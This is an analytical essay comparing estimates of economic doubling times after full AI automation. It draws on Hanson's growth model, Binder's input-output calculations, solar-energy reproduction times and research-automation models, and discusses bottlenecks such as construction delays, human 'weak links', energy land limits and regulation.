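Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology (a) improves by 1 percent a year, the human population (h) grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes their rate of decline (p) about 0.35. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year and the second gives 45 percent. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

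Nearly all of that increase depends on computers still getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant, the second formula would give 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3 percent, which is no faster than growth before machine intelligence. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25 percent. Copying workers is not enough to speed up growth in this model because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling the labour, the computers and the other capital raises output by only 71 percent. He made that assumption to keep his estimate conservative, but he also assumed that capital never wears out and that investors can build it instantly, which makes growth faster.

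Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If people keep a fifth of labour's role because customers want human service, the doubling time is 27 months. If the three exponents are each 20 percent larger, it is less than six months, because the denominator of the second formula is then close to zero. In a version where technology improves with production experience, machines taking over only about 4 percent of labour's role cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more automation, there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

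Hanson argued that readers shouldn't reject such rates outright, since his historical projection had a median date of about 2025 for reaching a doubling time of one to two years. That date was wrong, but the error doesn't test the model's 18-month doubling time, which applies only once machines can do human jobs at a competitive cost.

### Estimates from industrial data

Binder bases his estimate on US input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other, and on data about the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from his technical series, uses these data to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

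To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents of equipment, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of the equipment. That leaves 45 cents to spend on new equipment, which expands the stock by 45/75, or 60 percent a year. For an economy with hundreds of industries, the same reasoning gives a set of equations that determine the highest possible growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it. This mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy, and far fewer consumer services.

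Binder then replaces every worker with a machine. A robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the physical work of about four people. Data centres provide the computing, with $425,000 of equipment and buildings replacing about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in just over two years with factories running their present hours.

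His main estimates allow for construction delays, poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply. If all output goes into growth, the economy doubles every 1.2 years when factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and every nine months when they run nonstop. If a plausible share of output goes to consumption instead, the doubling times are 2.2 years and 1.2 years. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

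These numbers measure physical output, while Hanson's forecast is about world product. Goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap and would then count for less in world product. If the output of steel, machines and electricity doubled every year, world product could therefore take longer than a year to double.

Binder's tables also help to explain why the economy as a whole would grow more slowly than Hanson's factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, counting what its suppliers use:

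| Industry | Time to replace its own capital |
|---|---|
| Computing | 10 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| All industries growing together | 10 months |

Hanson's doubling time of weeks to months is plausible for single industries, but with current production methods it is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy could double. A steel mill can soon make the steel for another mill, but the new mill also needs machinery, power and buildings, so the industries that supply those have to expand too.

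The present economy would also need several years to reach its fastest growth rate, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, energy output takes roughly four to five years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again. A transition of that length is close to Hanson's estimates, but the economy that follows it doubles every year or two.

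### Estimates that include better technology

Binder assumes no inventions beyond those that automate labour, so growth faster than he projects would have to come from better production methods. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for weekly doubling times. Most of the speed would come in the later stages, from technology that nobody has yet built.

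Energy is the best-studied part of this question. In an all-electric economy with today's solar farms, power generation would take about 1.6 years to replace its own capital, far longer than any other industry would take. Part 4 of Binder's series covers how much a design made for fast reproduction could shorten that time. Today's panels contain a lot of material so they can survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, and it can be far thinner.

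A system of this kind, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself in about ten days. If we count the factories that make it and the time they take to build, the system could double every 16 days. Doubling times for other versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days. Those versions rely on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes on a large scale.

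Energy alone therefore wouldn't prevent the economy from doubling within weeks, but every other industry would have to keep up. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but that chips, robots and vehicles might be harder because they depend on longer supply chains. If energy were free and nothing else about current methods changed, his model's highest growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five to six months.

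Growth models that include research can produce even faster growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models and find that automating production would be enough to change growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study what happens when machines also do research.

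New ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year. Automated research works against this because better technology in one field, such as chip design, speeds up research in others, and a larger economy can pay for more research. If these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years.

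No real economy can reach infinite output, so the simulation mainly shows that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The doubling time would fall from years to months to weeks, but the model does not show where it would settle.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | 18 months | Machines can do every job, and computer prices halve every two years |
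| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | Full automation with US production methods of 2017 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, with consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | The same methods, with part of output going to people |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, energy supply only | 9 to 23 days | New solar designs, with no other industry holding growth back |
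| Davidson and colleagues | Keeps falling, with infinite output within six years | Fully automated software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere |

Many people who expect "explosive" growth mean growth near the slow end of this range or below it, such as the 30 percent a year in Open Philanthropy's definition. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates most tasks. The other gives 10 to 20 percent, mostly near the low end, and uses growth of 20 percent a year as an example, which would double the economy in almost four years. Even the more optimistic forecast therefore doesn't support Hanson's doubling times of weeks or months.

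### What could keep growth slower

People may continue to do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that these "weak links" would hold back an AI-driven growth explosion, because output depends on the slow tasks as well as the fast ones. They estimate that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps most by moving work from people to faster-improving machines, and this benefit is limited while people still do important tasks.

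Binder answers that people freed from other work could take over the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI could probably do the last tasks too. This is a good reply for an economy that doubles every year, since 20-fold growth would take more than four years. If the economy doubled every month, that growth would take a little over four months, leaving hardly any time to retrain people or automate the remaining tasks.

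Construction time is a similar problem. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years. Part 1 of Binder's series expects robot crews to need three to six months, so that a typical piece of equipment or material sits idle for two or three months before the factory opens. Waiting is expensive in a fast-growing economy, because the same resources could have gone into something that was already producing. A delay raises the effective cost of capital by a factor of

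2^(delay / doubling time)

During a three-month delay, an economy that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1.2, one that doubles every month by a factor of 8, and one that doubles every two weeks by a factor of about 90. An economy could not double monthly if factories took months to build. The energy estimate of 9 to 23 days depends on assuming that plants can be built within days and that materials move almost immediately between steps. Transport delays of up to 12 days at each step would raise the shortest doubling time to as much as a month.

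Chip production could be especially slow to double. A commenter on Part 1 thought even yearly doublings of advanced chip production might be difficult, since the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could compensate for long delays by building more capacity in advance. The commenter doubted that extra spending could speed up production that much.

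Raw materials are less of a problem at first. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth very little. In an economy ten times the present size, mining a tonne of copper would take about three times as much capital, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short sooner, since building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

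The land available for solar panels limits how long fast growth could last. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and covering all its land with solar panels would supply about 6,000, roughly 330 times as much, or a little over eight doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would cover the land within nine years, and one that doubled every two weeks would do so in about four months. Better efficiency, nuclear power or energy from space could allow growth to continue for longer. But nearly all the energy an economy uses on Earth ends up as heat, so nuclear power would eventually warm the planet directly.

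Regulation could slow growth without banning anything. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because any country that allowed robots would become far richer than its neighbours and gain a much larger industrial base for weapons. That argument applies less to ordinary rules. A six-month permit has little effect on an economy that doubles every 20 years, but an economy could not double every month if every new factory needed one.

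New ideas may also become too hard to find. Doubling in weeks would depend on them because it needs production methods much better than today's, though Binder's yearly doubling does not. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion and much faster technological progress, but its forecasts of economic growth are orders of magnitude lower than those of the best-known advocates of explosive growth.

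A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right. The input-output tables are good evidence of what existing machines could do with unlimited labour, but they don't show whether AI will provide that labour, or whether owners and governments would choose to put most of the output into growth.

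### A small sector that is already growing fast

If a new growth mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the new rate, as Hanson suggests, such a sector should exist well before total output speeds up. Suppose that one produces 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every year. It will be 100 times as large, and equal to 10 percent of today's output, in 6.6 years. (If the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year in the meantime, the sector takes just over seven years to reach a 10 percent share.)

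For most of that time, the sector would be hard to see in world growth figures. At 0.1 percent of output, it would add a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth. At 1 percent, it would add about one point, which is still within normal year-to-year variation. The change would be obvious only in the last three years or so.

Most such sectors slow down, though, and even a moderate slowdown makes a big difference:

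| How the sector grows | Time from 0.1 to 10 percent of today's output |
|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 7 months |
| Doubles every three months | 20 months |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 years |
| Doubles in one year, then each doubling takes 20 percent longer | 12 years |
| Doubles in one year, then each doubling takes 50 percent longer | 28 years |

Part 2 of Binder's series has a version of this example in which the sector also receives money from outside. Investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they produce and grow at a rate g. If capital is worth k years of output, the new sector matches the old economy after

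t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·k/f)

Because of the logarithm, the amount of investment matters much less than the growth rate. The economy doubles in about five years if 13 percent of output goes into the automated sector each year, and in about twelve years if only 0.1 percent does.

Robots are one candidate for such a sector. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use comparable products, factory construction times and the supply of parts to study how quickly makers could expand production if robots became able to do most manual work. According to figures from their organisation, Epoch AI, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, output of established kinds of robot has doubled in 10 to 16 months, and makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Those rates fit Binder's yearly doubling much better than Hanson's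 weeks or months.

AI services are the other obvious candidate, but their revenue overstates their size. A sector's share of world output depends on its value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. In the US data that Binder uses, data-centre operators spend about 45 percent of their revenue on such purchases. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so a sector with the same costs as those operators would need about $180 billion in revenue to produce 0.1 percent of it, or $100 billion of value added. Adding up the revenue of AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers would overstate the sector's size further, because developers pay cloud companies, which pay chip makers, and the same dollar would be counted several times.

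Computing capacity is an even less direct measure. In Hanson's 1998 model, doubling the number of ordinary computers raises output by only 1.4 percent while people still do the jobs, but by about 21 percent once machines do nearly all the work. So capacity could double every year for a long time with little effect on the economy, then have a much larger effect without growing any faster.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should eventually show whether AI is transforming growth. On 1 July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An AI sector that doubled every year could still be too small to affect these indicators. If it doubled every month, it could grow from 0.1 to 10 percent of world output in about seven months.
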